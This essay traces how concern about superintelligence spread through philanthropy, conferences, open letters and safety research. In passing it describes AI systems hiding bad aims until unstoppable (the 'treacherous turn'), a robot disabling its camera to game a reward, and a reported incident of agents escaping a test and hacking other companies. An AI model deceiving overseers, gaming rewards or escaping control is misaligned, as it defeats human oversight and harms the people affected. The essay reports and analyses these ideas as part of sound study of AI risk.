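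Karnofsky's reasons for changing his mind are believable because they match a test he had set in 2011, when he gave the silence of knowledgeable people as a main reason for doubt. By 2016 many of them had spoken, and some were worried. But these people were not independent of the network. Bostrom had written his book at the Future of Humanity Institute, and the network had organised the conference and paid for the research grants. Karnofsky's technical advisers included Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, AI researchers who took the risk seriously and were his friends.

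He did not fully adopt Yudkowsky's position, either. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, groups him with Amodei and Christiano, who thought that AI would improve gradually and that making it safe was less hopeless than MIRI believed. On that view, funding research was useful because researchers could study existing systems and learn as they went. In 2016 Open Philanthropy expressed strong reservations about MIRI's research but still gave it $500,000. It gave another $3.75 million in 2017, and in 2020 it awarded $7.7 million over two years. By April 2026 its gifts to MIRI came to $15.9 million, almost ten times what Thiel had given.

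### The big money

Open Philanthropy soon became the largest funder of work on AI risk. Campos and Schiff put its grants in this field at $330 million by 2023. Nearly all of the money came from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The grantmaker, now called Coefficient Giving, has kept giving since, so the total as of 2026 is higher. Campos runs an AI safety nonprofit, so he is well informed but not neutral.

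Tallinn gives mostly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Each recommender estimates how much good another dollar would do at each applicant, and a program combines the estimates. The fund designed this method so that one enthusiastic recommender can be enough to win an applicant a grant, which avoids a problem Yudkowsky had complained about in 2002, that of committees afraid of looking foolish. The online guide *Longtermist Funders* puts the fund's grants at $141 million since 2019, including $34.33 million in 2025, 86% of which went to AI safety. Those figures need checking against the fund's own records, but they are of the right order of magnitude, since Tallinn was already giving $15–20 million a year by 2021.

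Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, made the largest single gift. In 2021 the makers of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, sent him an enormous quantity of it without being asked. He gave part of it to FLI, which valued the gift at about $665 million. Yet ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* shows FLI with only $6.35 million in assets at the end of 2024, after spending $17.4 million that year. At that rate the gift would have lasted 38 years, so most of it must have lost its value or gone to other organisations.

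Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the FTX Future Fund in February 2022, with the effective altruist philosopher William MacAskill among its advisers. By September it listed about $160 million in grants and investments for work on AI, pandemics and other causes. In November FTX collapsed, and the fund's staff resigned, warning that it would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud for taking his customers' money. Some charities had planned their budgets around grants that never came, and others returned money that FTX's creditors could claim.

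| Funder | Years | Sum | Recipient | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brian and Sabine Atkins | until 2002 | $24,000 a year and free housing | Yudkowsky's post at the Singularity Institute | Yudkowsky |
| Peter Thiel | 2006–2015 | $1.6 million | MIRI | MIRI |
| James Martin | 2005 | a small part of more than £70 million | Future of Humanity Institute | Ough |
| Elon Musk | 2015 | $10 million | FLI | Campos and Schiff |
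| Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, through Open Philanthropy | to 2023 | $330 million | researchers, universities and nonprofits | Campos and Schiff |
| Jaan Tallinn and others, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2019–2025 | about $141 million, mostly for AI | mainly nonprofits | *Longtermist Funders* |
| Vitalik Buterin | 2021 | about $665 million when given | FLI | FLI's accounts |
| Vitalik Buterin | to April 2026 | $5.4 million | MIRI | MIRI |
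| FTX Future Fund | 2022 | about $160 million promised, for all causes | nonprofits, companies and individuals | the fund's own list |

The table leaves out people who did not want to be in it. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists twelve donors who have each given at least $500,000, apparently in order of size, though it omits a few others, such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund. An anonymous Ethereum investor who gave in 2018 and 2021 is at the top, above Open Philanthropy. If the order is by size, this investor is MIRI's largest donor and has given more than $15.9 million. Any history built around Thiel, Tallinn, Musk and Moskovitz is therefore shaped partly by which donors let their names appear.

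### Gifts and investments

Several of the network's funders both donated money and invested in companies. Unlike a donation, an investment gives funders a stake they can sell, which gains value if the company succeeds. The funders' critics say that they profited from a technology they called dangerous.

Open Philanthropy donated $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, almost four-fifths as much as the $38 million given by Musk, who is much better known as OpenAI's patron. The grant brought Karnofsky a seat on the board. Open Philanthropy disclosed at the time that Karnofsky lived in the same house as Amodei and Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, and that he was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The disclosure let outsiders judge the grant, but Karnofsky was still helping to send a large sum to his housemates' employer.

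People within the movement mostly had a different complaint, that the money helped OpenAI succeed and so sped up AI. According to a reply that Campos and Schiff trace to Moskovitz, OpenAI would not have failed without the grant but would have raised money a little earlier or from someone else, and the grant may have given Open Philanthropy some say over safety.

The two parts of this reply are hard to reconcile, because if OpenAI could easily have replaced the money, it had little reason to give up a board seat for it. Perhaps it also wanted Karnofsky's advice or goodwill. The seat later mattered in a way nobody could have planned. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, and Helen Toner, who had once worked for Open Philanthropy, joined it the same year and voted to dismiss Altman in 2023. Her employer, a research centre in Washington, had started in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy.

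The funders bought shares in Anthropic. Tallinn led its $124 million first investment round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. Bankman-Fried led the $580 million second round in 2022, and FTX supplied about $500 million of it. That is more than everything Open Philanthropy had given to the field by 2023, but it was an investment rather than charity. FTX's bankruptcy managers later sold the shares for about $1.3 billion to help repay its customers.

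Critics object that people with shares in Anthropic also fund groups that advise governments on AI, and might favour rules that suit Anthropic. Karnofsky's position looks especially awkward because he married Daniela Amodei, who became Anthropic's president, and he joined the company himself in 2025. Moskovitz has reportedly moved Anthropic shares worth about $500 million into a nonprofit vehicle so that he would not profit from them personally, though he could still want the company to do well because the proceeds will go to his favourite causes.

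Tallinn has voiced his doubts publicly, telling the news site Semafor in 2023 that it was great to have a company focused on safety, but that it also meant proliferation. He co-founded FLI, which has since called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can control it. Such a ban would presumably reduce the value of his shares, so self-interest is a poor explanation for his campaigning. Anthropic later raised far more from Google and Amazon than from its first backers, which weakens the usual defence of investments like his, that they keep out owners who care less about safety.

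### Why the sums do not add up

Nobody should add up the table to get a total. The same dollar can appear several times, even when every organisation reports it honestly.

MIRI's donor list shows $1.63 million from Tallinn, $3.37 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $1.10 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which distributed Tallinn's money until the fund took over in 2019. If all of this money was originally his, he gave MIRI $6.1 million, almost four times the amount listed under his name. Adding Tallinn's own total to the two organisations' totals, however, would overstate his giving by counting some of his money twice.

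Grantmakers also fund one another. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute* lists four grants for general support between 2017 and 2020, totaling $626,000, and FLI has given MIRI $412,252. Moskovitz's money could have reached MIRI through Open Philanthropy and then FLI, and appeared in three sets of accounts. Newer schemes mix the sources further. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a fund called Lightcone Commons started in 2026 with money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund, which itself collects donations from others.

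Matched donations can also be counted twice. MIRI reported in *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* that it received $1.8 million directly from individuals, or $3.4 million including matching funds. Its donor list credits people with both their own gifts and the matching funds they attracted. If the list also credits whoever supplied the match, it counts the $1.6 million in matching funds twice.

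Pledges can also be mistaken for payments. Campos and Schiff write that Musk, Thiel, Altman and others donated $1 billion to OpenAI, but that was only the amount the founders had pledged.

### Small change for the industry

A cautious estimate of current giving can avoid most of this overlap. Open Philanthropy gave $330 million over the eight years to 2023, or about $41 million a year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's AI grants in 2025 came to about $30 million and FLI's 2024 spending to $17 million, for a total of about $88 million. Open Philanthropy has probably given more than its average in recent years, and smaller funders also contribute, so $100 million a year is a reasonable low estimate and $500 million a generous high one.

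Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, gives the four companies' planned capital spending for the year. Against that:

- $100 million ÷ $725 billion = 0.014%, or $1 for every $7,250
- $500 million ÷ $725 billion = 0.07%, or $1 for every $1,450

At that rate the four companies spend $100 million about every 70 minutes. The comparison is rough because some of their money goes to warehouses and ordinary computing, and the philanthropic figure leaves out safety research that AI companies fund themselves. Even so, the network clearly did not spread its concern by outspending the companies. Their spending also paid for the visible progress in AI that, under the rival explanation, worried people regardless of the network's efforts.

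The figures measure how hard the funders tried but not how much difference they made, a limit the movement's own donors accept in principle. Campos and Schiff explain that a grant's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, not the researcher's whole output. If ten other teams were working on the same question, she may have added very little. Environmental charities can at least measure carbon dioxide or water quality, but nobody can count extinctions that didn't happen. Funders disagree even about whether some of the work did harm. Lightcone Infrastructure, a rationalist nonprofit, closed one of its main programmes because it seriously doubted whether the programme had done more good than harm, given how much it might have helped to speed up AI.

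A gift's effect is easiest to see when the recipient had no other source of money. OpenAI in 2017 had other rich people to ask, and the Singularity Institute in 2010 could have covered its costs without Thiel. But in November 2002 Yudkowsky had four months' money and some savings, so the Atkinses' $24,000 a year may have made more difference to the history of concern about superintelligence than Open Philanthropy's $30 million. Ranking grants by size would not show this.

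## Books, conferences and open letters: how scientists came to endorse the concern

James Martin's money helped start the Oxford institute where Nick Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence*, which came out in July 2014. Yudkowsky, Hanson and Omohundro had worked through most of its arguments several years earlier in blog posts and papers, and Burden et al. treat the book largely as a collection of existing ideas. But Bostrom organized those ideas, defined his terms and published with Oxford University Press, so professors could now cite the argument without citing a blog.

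He also made an old quarrel easier to follow. Yudkowsky and Hanson had disagreed for years about whether a machine that improved itself would speed up or run into harder and harder problems. Bostrom wrote the question as a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the machine, and recalcitrance is how hard the machine is to improve. If the machine does all the work itself, the effort grows in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance then stays the same, intelligence doubles at regular intervals, like savings at compound interest. If recalcitrance doubles whenever intelligence does, the two cancel out and intelligence rises by the same amount each year. If recalcitrance halves each time intelligence doubles, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, as in Yudkowsky's 1996 letter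 to Andreessen. Bostrom thought an abrupt rise more likely than a slow one. But nobody had measured recalcitrance, so Hanson could accept the equation without changing his opinion.

Engineers new to the argument often suggest giving the machine a modest goal. Bostrom's counterexample is a machine that must make one million paperclips and then shut down. It can never be quite certain that it has counted correctly, so it keeps counting, and it could become slightly more certain by turning the planet into counting equipment. Another common suggestion is to test the machine before releasing it. Bostrom replied that a weak machine with bad aims would have good reason to behave well until people could no longer stop it and only then act on those aims, a change he called the "treacherous turn". This is a serious problem for testing, and it makes the argument frustrating to debate, because a machine's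 good behaviour can never count as evidence against the argument.

In August 2014 Musk tweeted that the book was worth reading and that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The following January, Bill Gates wrote on Reddit that he agreed with Musk and did not understand why some people were unconcerned. Neither man did AI research, so their praise is better evidence of the book's reach than of its quality. It also can't explain every warning that year, because Stephen Hawking, the AI researcher Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek published a newspaper article on the dangers of superintelligent machines about two months before the book appeared.

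### Four days in Puerto Rico

Tegmark has been open about wanting to make the concern mainstream. He told Wiblin and Harris (2022), in *Max Tegmark on how a 'put-up-or-shut-up' resolution led him to work*, that he used to complain that AI safety "really needed to be more mainstream". He then made a New Year's resolution to stop complaining about things unless he was doing something about them, and the Puerto Rico conference followed. He dated the resolution to 1 January 2015, but the conference opened the next day and he had helped to found the Future of Life Institute (FLI) the previous March, so he probably made it a year earlier. His account of his motive is still useful because it fits what he and his colleagues did.

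According to the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), Jaan Tallinn, FLI and Tallinn's Cambridge centre provided the funding and organisational support. The conference had an eleven-person scientific committee, whose invitation carried more weight with AI researchers than one from Yudkowsky would have. The committee included all three founders of DeepMind, as well as Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook. It also included Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who had chaired an inquiry into the long-term future of AI in 2008 and 2009 for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main professional society.

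The programme also gave people with no interest in superintelligence a reason to come. Economists discussed jobs, and lawyers discussed who should pay when a self-driving car kills someone. A session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" had talks by Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk, and a panel that included Vernor Vinge and Yudkowsky. The caption to the group photograph names about 80 people, including Ilya Sutskever, Robin Hanson and Google's general counsel, but not Larry Page.

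The organisers wanted "candid and constructive discussions", so they let no journalists in, and nobody could share a talk or a remark without the speaker's permission. A researcher who wondered aloud whether AI could kill everyone risked making headlines and being laughed at by colleagues. Because of this privacy, we have a programme and some slides, but no record of who argued with whom or whether anyone changed their mind.

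### A letter almost anyone could sign

The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the open letter that came out of the conference, calls for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and says that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It does not contain the words "extinction" or "superintelligence".

The stronger claims are in a research agenda attached to the letter, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) published under the letter's title. The agenda begins with unemployment, driverless cars and privacy. Machines that resist being switched off appear near the end, and superintelligence comes last, alongside a passage from the 2008–09 inquiry that records "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion.

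To justify studying the subject anyway, they compare the research to home insurance, which people buy because a fire is possible, even if they don't expect one. They add that Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. That example shows that experts can be wrong, but one case can't show how often they are. The insurance comparison is better because the research would cost little, although insurers know roughly how many houses burn down and nobody has a comparable figure for superintelligence.

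People signed the letter because its wording described things engineers already wanted. One example in the agenda is a robot vacuum cleaner that has to clean up as much dirt as possible, so it dumps its container on the floor and cleans up the same dirt again. The paperclip machine goes wrong in much the same way, but people can discuss a vacuum cleaner without feeling silly. The signatories also asked for research rather than restrictions, so computer scientists who signed were asking for more work in their own field.

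CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported just over 70 signatories on 11 January, and the total eventually passed 11,000. The signatories included Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who later shared the Turing Award for their work on deep learning. Musk, Yudkowsky and Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, also signed.

The organisers got these signatures by leaving most of the concern, including its urgency, out of the letter. Nobody who signed had to agree that superintelligence was possible, let alone dangerous. CRASSH's *The future of artificial intelligence*, a Cambridge account that strongly supports the letter, puts human-level AI "decades away, or possibly even centuries". Some people still called the agenda "anti-AI", a label that Russell and his co-authors reject.

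Journalists put back much of the alarm that the organisers had left out of the letter. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* reposts one news story about this mild letter. The Future of Life Institute's *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015) lists coverage by the BBC, the Financial Times and many others, just above the news of Musk's $10 million gift. A reader of the headlines could easily think that famous scientists feared the machines, though they had agreed only that AI should do what people want.

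*AI Open Letter Signatories* (2016), from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), explains that FLI staff confirm some signatures by contacting the person or finding a public declaration. These checks establish who signed, but not why. We can safely conclude from the 2015 list that leading AI researchers no longer minded appearing beside Yudkowsky, a real change that FLI had worked hard to bring about.

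### Russell's own route

Russell has a better claim than most to have reached the concern through his own work. The first edition of his textbook with Norvig, in 1995, ended with the question of what would happen if AI succeeded. In 1998 he proposed what became known as inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what people want from what they do. He began with a technical question about learning, but later used the idea to answer Bostrom's worry about goals, by proposing machines designed to be uncertain about what people want.

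In 2016 Russell and three Berkeley colleagues showed how this uncertainty could lead a machine to let its owner switch it off. Suppose a machine calculates that its plan has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. The owner knows which it is and will switch the machine off if the plan is bad.

- If the machine disables the switch and goes ahead: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = +2
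- If it leaves the decision to the owner: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = +6

The machine does better by leaving the switch alone. This advantage shrinks as the machine grows more confident in its plan, and disappears once it is certain. The advantage also depends on an owner who seldom uses the switch by mistake. The result shows that a machine could have a reason to accept correction, but not that engineers can build a machine that keeps that reason.

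Russell had ties to the network. A later edition of the textbook cited Yudkowsky, and he wrote the 2014 newspaper article with Tegmark soon after FLI began. But he had asked the question, and had part of his answer, before the Singularity Institute existed. He also made the concern safer for other scientists to discuss, since many of them had learned AI from his book.

### What changed for Hinton and Bengio

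Hinton and Bengio signed the 2015 letter, but both date their alarm to 2023. After leaving Google that spring, Hinton told the New York Times that he no longer thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more.

Geoffrey Hinton explained his concern more fully to MIT Technology Review. The human brain has about 100 trillion connections, while the largest language models had at most about a trillion, yet GPT-4 held far more knowledge than any one person. The models might therefore have a better way of learning than the brain. They can also share what they learn more easily, because a thousand copies of a model can each be trained on different material and then pool the results by exchanging the numbers that store them, whereas people have to explain things to one another.

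These are reasons to expect very capable machines, but Hinton seems to have accepted much earlier that such machines could be dangerous. In 2015 he told the New Yorker that he did not expect them before 2070, but that less intelligent things had a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. The new models mainly changed his view of how soon such machines would arrive. According to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023), he had also held back from criticising any company while he worked for Google.

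Bengio has written that he already knew the arguments, partly from Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, but did not act on them because human-level AI looked so far off. After ChatGPT made it look much closer, he began to worry about his children's and grandson's future.

Hinton and Bengio both credit the new models for their change of mind, and neither credits Yudkowsky or a grant. But someone who suddenly expects superintelligence within decades still has to decide whether it will be dangerous, and by 2023 there was a well-known argument that it would be. The network had done much to develop and publicise that argument, so it probably influenced what the two men concluded, though it didn't determine when they reached that conclusion.

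LeCun shared their prize, signed the same letter in 2015 and watched the same models improve, but he still rejects the fear of extinction and thinks language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. The models' behaviour was therefore not enough to persuade every expert who understood them.

### Asking for more

The 2015 letter had left out superintelligence, but later organisers gradually brought it back. FLI's next conference, at Asilomar in California in January 2017, produced 23 principles that mention it. One of them, quoted in *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, is that superintelligence should serve "widely shared ethical ideals". Bengio and LeCun both signed the principles, which were voluntary and did not require anyone to stop what they were doing.

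In March 2023 FLI called for a six-month pause in training any system more powerful than GPT-4. Its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, describes AI companies as locked in an "out-of-control race". Musk signed because he feared for human survival, and the psychologist Gary Marcus because he was worried about propaganda. Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI, signed although he did not think a six-month pause was the best idea. Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of a paper that the letter cites, objected that the letter neglected people AI was already harming. No leading company paused, and Musk had registered his own AI company, xAI, in the same month the letter was published.

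Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a statement that made a stronger claim but demanded much less. *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers wanted to make it easier to voice the concern and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared it. If a hundred researchers are all privately worried but each thinks the others would laugh, none of them speaks up, and none learns that the others are worried too. A public list of names solves this problem, even if it contains no new argument.

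Fortune noted that Altman, Hassabis and Hinton signed the statement but not the earlier pause letter, while Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak signed only the pause letter. Altman and Hassabis, the heads of OpenAI and DeepMind, were willing to say publicly that AI might cause human extinction, but they had not joined a call for a six-month pause in building more powerful systems. They may not have fully believed the warning, or they may equally have believed it and expected a rival to keep building if they stopped.

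FLI went furthest in October 2025, when it called for a ban on developing superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* describes the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. FLI's *Media room* lists signatories including Steve Bannon, the actor Stephen Fry and Susan Rice, who was Obama's national security adviser. Fry's signature shows that a public figure could endorse the concern without embarrassment, though it is not evidence about the technology.

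The next big appeal, "Pacing the Frontier", came from employees of the AI companies. More than 1,200 had signed it by the day after its release on 28 July 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reproduced the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

| Appeal | Wording | Organiser and funder | Signatories | Demand | Source |
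|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar principles, January 2017 | superintelligence for "all humanity" | FLI, whose donors included Musk | AI researchers, including Bengio and LeCun | follow voluntary principles | *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | "out-of-control race" | FLI, after Vitalik Buterin's gift | Musk, Bengio, Wozniak, Marcus | pause the largest training runs for six months | *Pause Giant AI Experiments* |
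| Extinction statement, May 2023 | "risk of extinction" | Center for AI Safety, with donors including Open Philanthropy | Altman, Hassabis, Hinton, Bengio | treat the risk as a global priority | Center for AI Safety |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" | FLI | Hinton, Bengio, Bannon, Rice; more than 134,000 in all | a ban until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public supports it | Center for AI Safety; count from Future of Life Institute |
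| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | "deliberately pace the frontier" | employees of AI companies; the text names no funder | Dario Amodei and more than 1,200 employees | US support for international tools to control the pace | thezvi |

FLI organised three of the five letters, and Open Philanthropy had funded the organiser of another. The number of signatures therefore partly reflects how hard the network worked to collect them. Not every prominent letter about AI belongs in the table. *CMS's 'We Must Act Now' (2026)*, from a law firm, describes a statement that more than 200 economists, researchers and executives released two weeks before "Pacing the Frontier". The statement warned about AI's effect on the economy, and people could sign it without fearing extinction.

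### Warnings from employees

A week before the employees published their appeal, OpenAI revealed that its own agents had escaped a test and hacked into Hugging Face and another company. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally". The breach helps to explain why so many people wanted to act that July on the decades-old argument that AI might escape control.

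The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown, because no company or country wants to slow down alone. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the signatories disagree with one another. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might urgently need a slowdown or even an indefinite ban. A colleague who also signed opposed any stop and hoped for a future with many superintelligences.

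The wording made this possible. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, objected to the opening statement that a better future "is not guaranteed". He wrote that experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% or a 90% chance of destroying civilisation, and that engineers who thought that about a bridge would close it. He also complained that "emerging risks" could mean hacked companies to a reader and human extinction to a signatory. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was "maximally ambiguous on purpose", but thought the organisers were right because a blunter text would have attracted fewer important signatories. The organisers in Puerto Rico had made much the same choice. By 2026, though, a text cautious enough for company executives could say that AI might develop "beyond our ability to understand or control" it.

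How much of the workforce signed? thezvi reproduces an early count that uses LinkedIn for the number of employees:

- Anthropic: 546 ÷ 5,567 = 9.8%
- OpenAI: 350 ÷ 10,473 = 3.3%
- Google and its DeepMind division: 199 ÷ 10,219 = 1.9%

The 90% of Anthropic's staff who hadn't signed may not have disagreed, since the count was made within hours of publication. LinkedIn's totals are also only approximate. Anthropic's higher share may reflect stronger concern, or only that it feels safe to sign something the chief executive has signed. Not everyone felt safe, though, and 267 of the 1,134 signatories (nearly a quarter) are anonymous in the copy of the launch-day list that akrolsmir (2026) saved as *Pacing the Frontier*.

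### A book, a resignation and an essay

The most uncompromising text was Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. Bostrom had written about how people might control a superintelligence, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody knows how to do this and that governments should stop everyone from building one. They compare training an AI to evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy. People then invented sweeteners that satisfy the taste without the energy. In the same way, they argue, companies reward an AI for useful behaviour but can't choose what it ends up wanting. Once it is powerful enough, it may find a way to get what it wants that doesn't include people.

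The comparison explains how training can go wrong, but it is weaker support for the claim that "everyone dies". Engineers can at least attempt to inspect an AI, notice a bad motive and try again, which evolution could not do with a brain. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that the attempt has to succeed before the machine is too powerful to correct, so much depends on how many warnings people get and whether they act on them.

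According to Zvi Mowshowitz, the book convinced Representative Greg Casar that AI was an existential risk, about a year before Casar and Bernie Sanders proposed their ban on superintelligence. If he is right, this is one of the clearest cases of a rationalist's writing directly persuading a lawmaker. However, Mowshowitz shares much of the authors' outlook and welcomed the result as proof that Yudkowsky's methods work.

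He considers Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 a tipping point in how seriously people took these warnings. Coxon's warning about extinction was familiar by then, but he gave up more to deliver it than a signatory does. The Indian broadcaster NDTV reported that he left before his shares had vested. Robert O'Callahan later resigned from Google because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, and he thought progress was already too fast. People rarely give up good jobs for a belief they don't hold, so resignations are strong evidence of sincerity, though no better than signatures as evidence that the belief is true.

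Mowshowitz also says that AI companies discourage their staff from talking about fear of AI, which he argues they would not do if they were using that fear as marketing. This counts against the crudest version of the commercial explanation, but a company might still benefit from a measured warning by its chief executive even if a blunt one from an employee would harm it.

Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI systems were starting to help build better AI systems "across the industry". He proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, agreement among the companies on how fast to go, and cooperation between countries. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed on the need to pace development and that Musk posted "Dario is right".

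Amodei was already advising Karnofsky a decade earlier, so he is a poor example of an outsider whom the network persuaded. His essay is better evidence of what a chief executive was prepared to promise. He could call for agreement among companies and between countries without slowing Anthropic down, because both depend on other people. But he also committed Anthropic to accepting outside evaluators whatever its rivals did, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Unlike a signature, that promise can be checked by looking at whether the evaluators arrive and what the companies let them see.

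## Publication counts and surveys: what changed among AI researchers

Research papers and surveys are better evidence than open letters of what AI researchers worked on and believed, including the many thousands who never signed one. A paper takes months of work and survey answers are usually anonymous, while signing a letter takes a minute and is public.

### From ideal agents to a cleaning robot

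Until about 2015, much of the technical work on controlling a superintelligence came from MIRI, and few machine-learning researchers found it useful. MIRI's staff studied idealised agents, which are mathematical descriptions of perfect reasoners. Nobody knew how engineers would build a superintelligence, so MIRI looked for results that would apply to any design.

One of its problems was how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that a machine hasn't yet checked. In standard probability theory, a reasoner knows every logical consequence of what it knows, so it must give "the billionth digit of pi is 7" a probability of either 0 or 1. A real machine that hasn't done the calculation should assign it a probability of about 10%. In 2016 MIRI researchers published a method for assigning such probabilities, but it was far too slow to use.

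Another problem concerned a machine that will build a better machine only if it can prove that the new one will act well. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that a consistent reasoner cannot prove, in general, that whatever it can prove is true. So the machine can fully trust only a successor that reasons from weaker assumptions than its own, and each later successor would need still weaker ones. These are real puzzles, but solving them would not have helped anyone training a network to recognise photographs.

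The turning point was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in June 2016. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané, three of its six authors, worked at Google. John Schulman worked at OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford and Paul Christiano was at Berkeley. They imagined a robot that cleans offices and described five ways it could cause an accident:

- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the fastest way across the room.
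- Reward hacking: its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it switches off its camera.
- Scalable oversight: its owner can't check everything it throws away, so it has to learn from a few answers that sweet wrappers are rubbish and a dropped phone is not.
- Safe exploration: it should experiment with ways of mopping, but never by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: habits it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

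A graduate student could test ideas about any of these on a simulated robot. The list also kept much of the older concern about superintelligence. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, the computer scientists Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller connect side effects with Bostrom's paperclip machine, and scalable oversight with the difficulty of supervising a superintelligence.

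Superintelligence was almost absent from the paper. Amodei and his colleagues mentioned Bostrom's extreme scenarios but set them aside, arguing that discussing them easily became speculative and that people could discuss accidents productively without them. None of the five problems is about a machine that redesigns itself or hides its aims until nobody can stop it, so researchers could work on them even if they thought Bostrom was wrong.

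The network contributed to this change. Amodei and Christiano were already advising Holden Karnofsky, and Christiano had support from FLI's 2015 grant round. But Google employed half of the authors and had its own reasons to want robots that don't damage their surroundings. MIRI also tried machine learning, then turned to research that it kept private. In late 2020 it told supporters that this research had largely failed.

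### Counting the papers

Roytburg and Miller also counted how many papers followed. They searched the proceedings of twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025 for 114 phrases typical of safety research and 102 typical of ethics research, then had a language model remove irrelevant papers. That left 6,442 papers out of 102,329. They classed papers with only safety phrases as safety, those with only ethics phrases as ethics, and the rest as mixed. The 2026 conference version of *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* gives yearly totals for the three classes combined.

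| Year | Safety, ethics and mixed papers | Change on previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 510 | |
| 2021 | 667 | +31% |
| 2022 | 938 | +41% |
| 2023 | 1,181 | +26% |
| 2024 | 1,871 | +58% |
| 2025 | 1,275 | incomplete |

The last complete year is 2024, because the 2025 proceedings of two of the largest conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, were not yet available. The total grew 3.7-fold in four years. Part of that increase reflects the growth of AI research in general. NeurIPS, for example, accepted about 1,900 papers in 2020 and about 4,000 in 2024. The biggest jump came after ChatGPT's release, but ChatGPT cannot have started the growth. The total had already risen by 84% by 2022, and researchers had written nearly all of that year's papers before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November.

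Safety is still a small part of the field. Over the six years, 2,874 papers were purely about safety, or 2.8% of all papers at the twelve conferences. Adding the 609 mixed papers brings the share to 3.4%. That is probably too high for AI research as a whole, because three of the twelve conferences specialise in safety, security or ethics. On the other hand, Roytburg and Miller left out nearly everything on LessWrong, as well as preprints, where AI companies publish much of their safety work.

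The count does not show how many of these papers are about superintelligence, since a paper on whether a self-driving car still recognises pedestrians in fog could contain the search phrases. The same method finds 2,959 papers purely about ethics, slightly more than about safety. So a field that studies harm from AI could reach this size with little of the network's money, which is evidence that progress in AI was the main cause. But safety researchers mostly had to argue from imagined cases, so they may have needed the network's help more than ethics researchers did.

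### Two groups that seldom write together

AI ethics is a useful comparison only if the two fields are fairly separate. Roytburg and Miller tested this by examining co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in their collection. They found that 83.1% of the links between co-authors were within the same field. The figure would be about half if two groups of about equal size chose co-authors at random. More than 85% of the links between the fields came from just 5% of the papers.

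Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaborations between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics, but by their own definitions that can't be right. Someone who has written only safety papers can't have written one with someone who has written only ethics papers. Any link between safety and ethics researchers must involve one of the 2,328 authors, just over half, whose work contains both kinds of phrase. The published percentages are consistent if Roytburg and Miller counted each of these people in the field they leaned towards.

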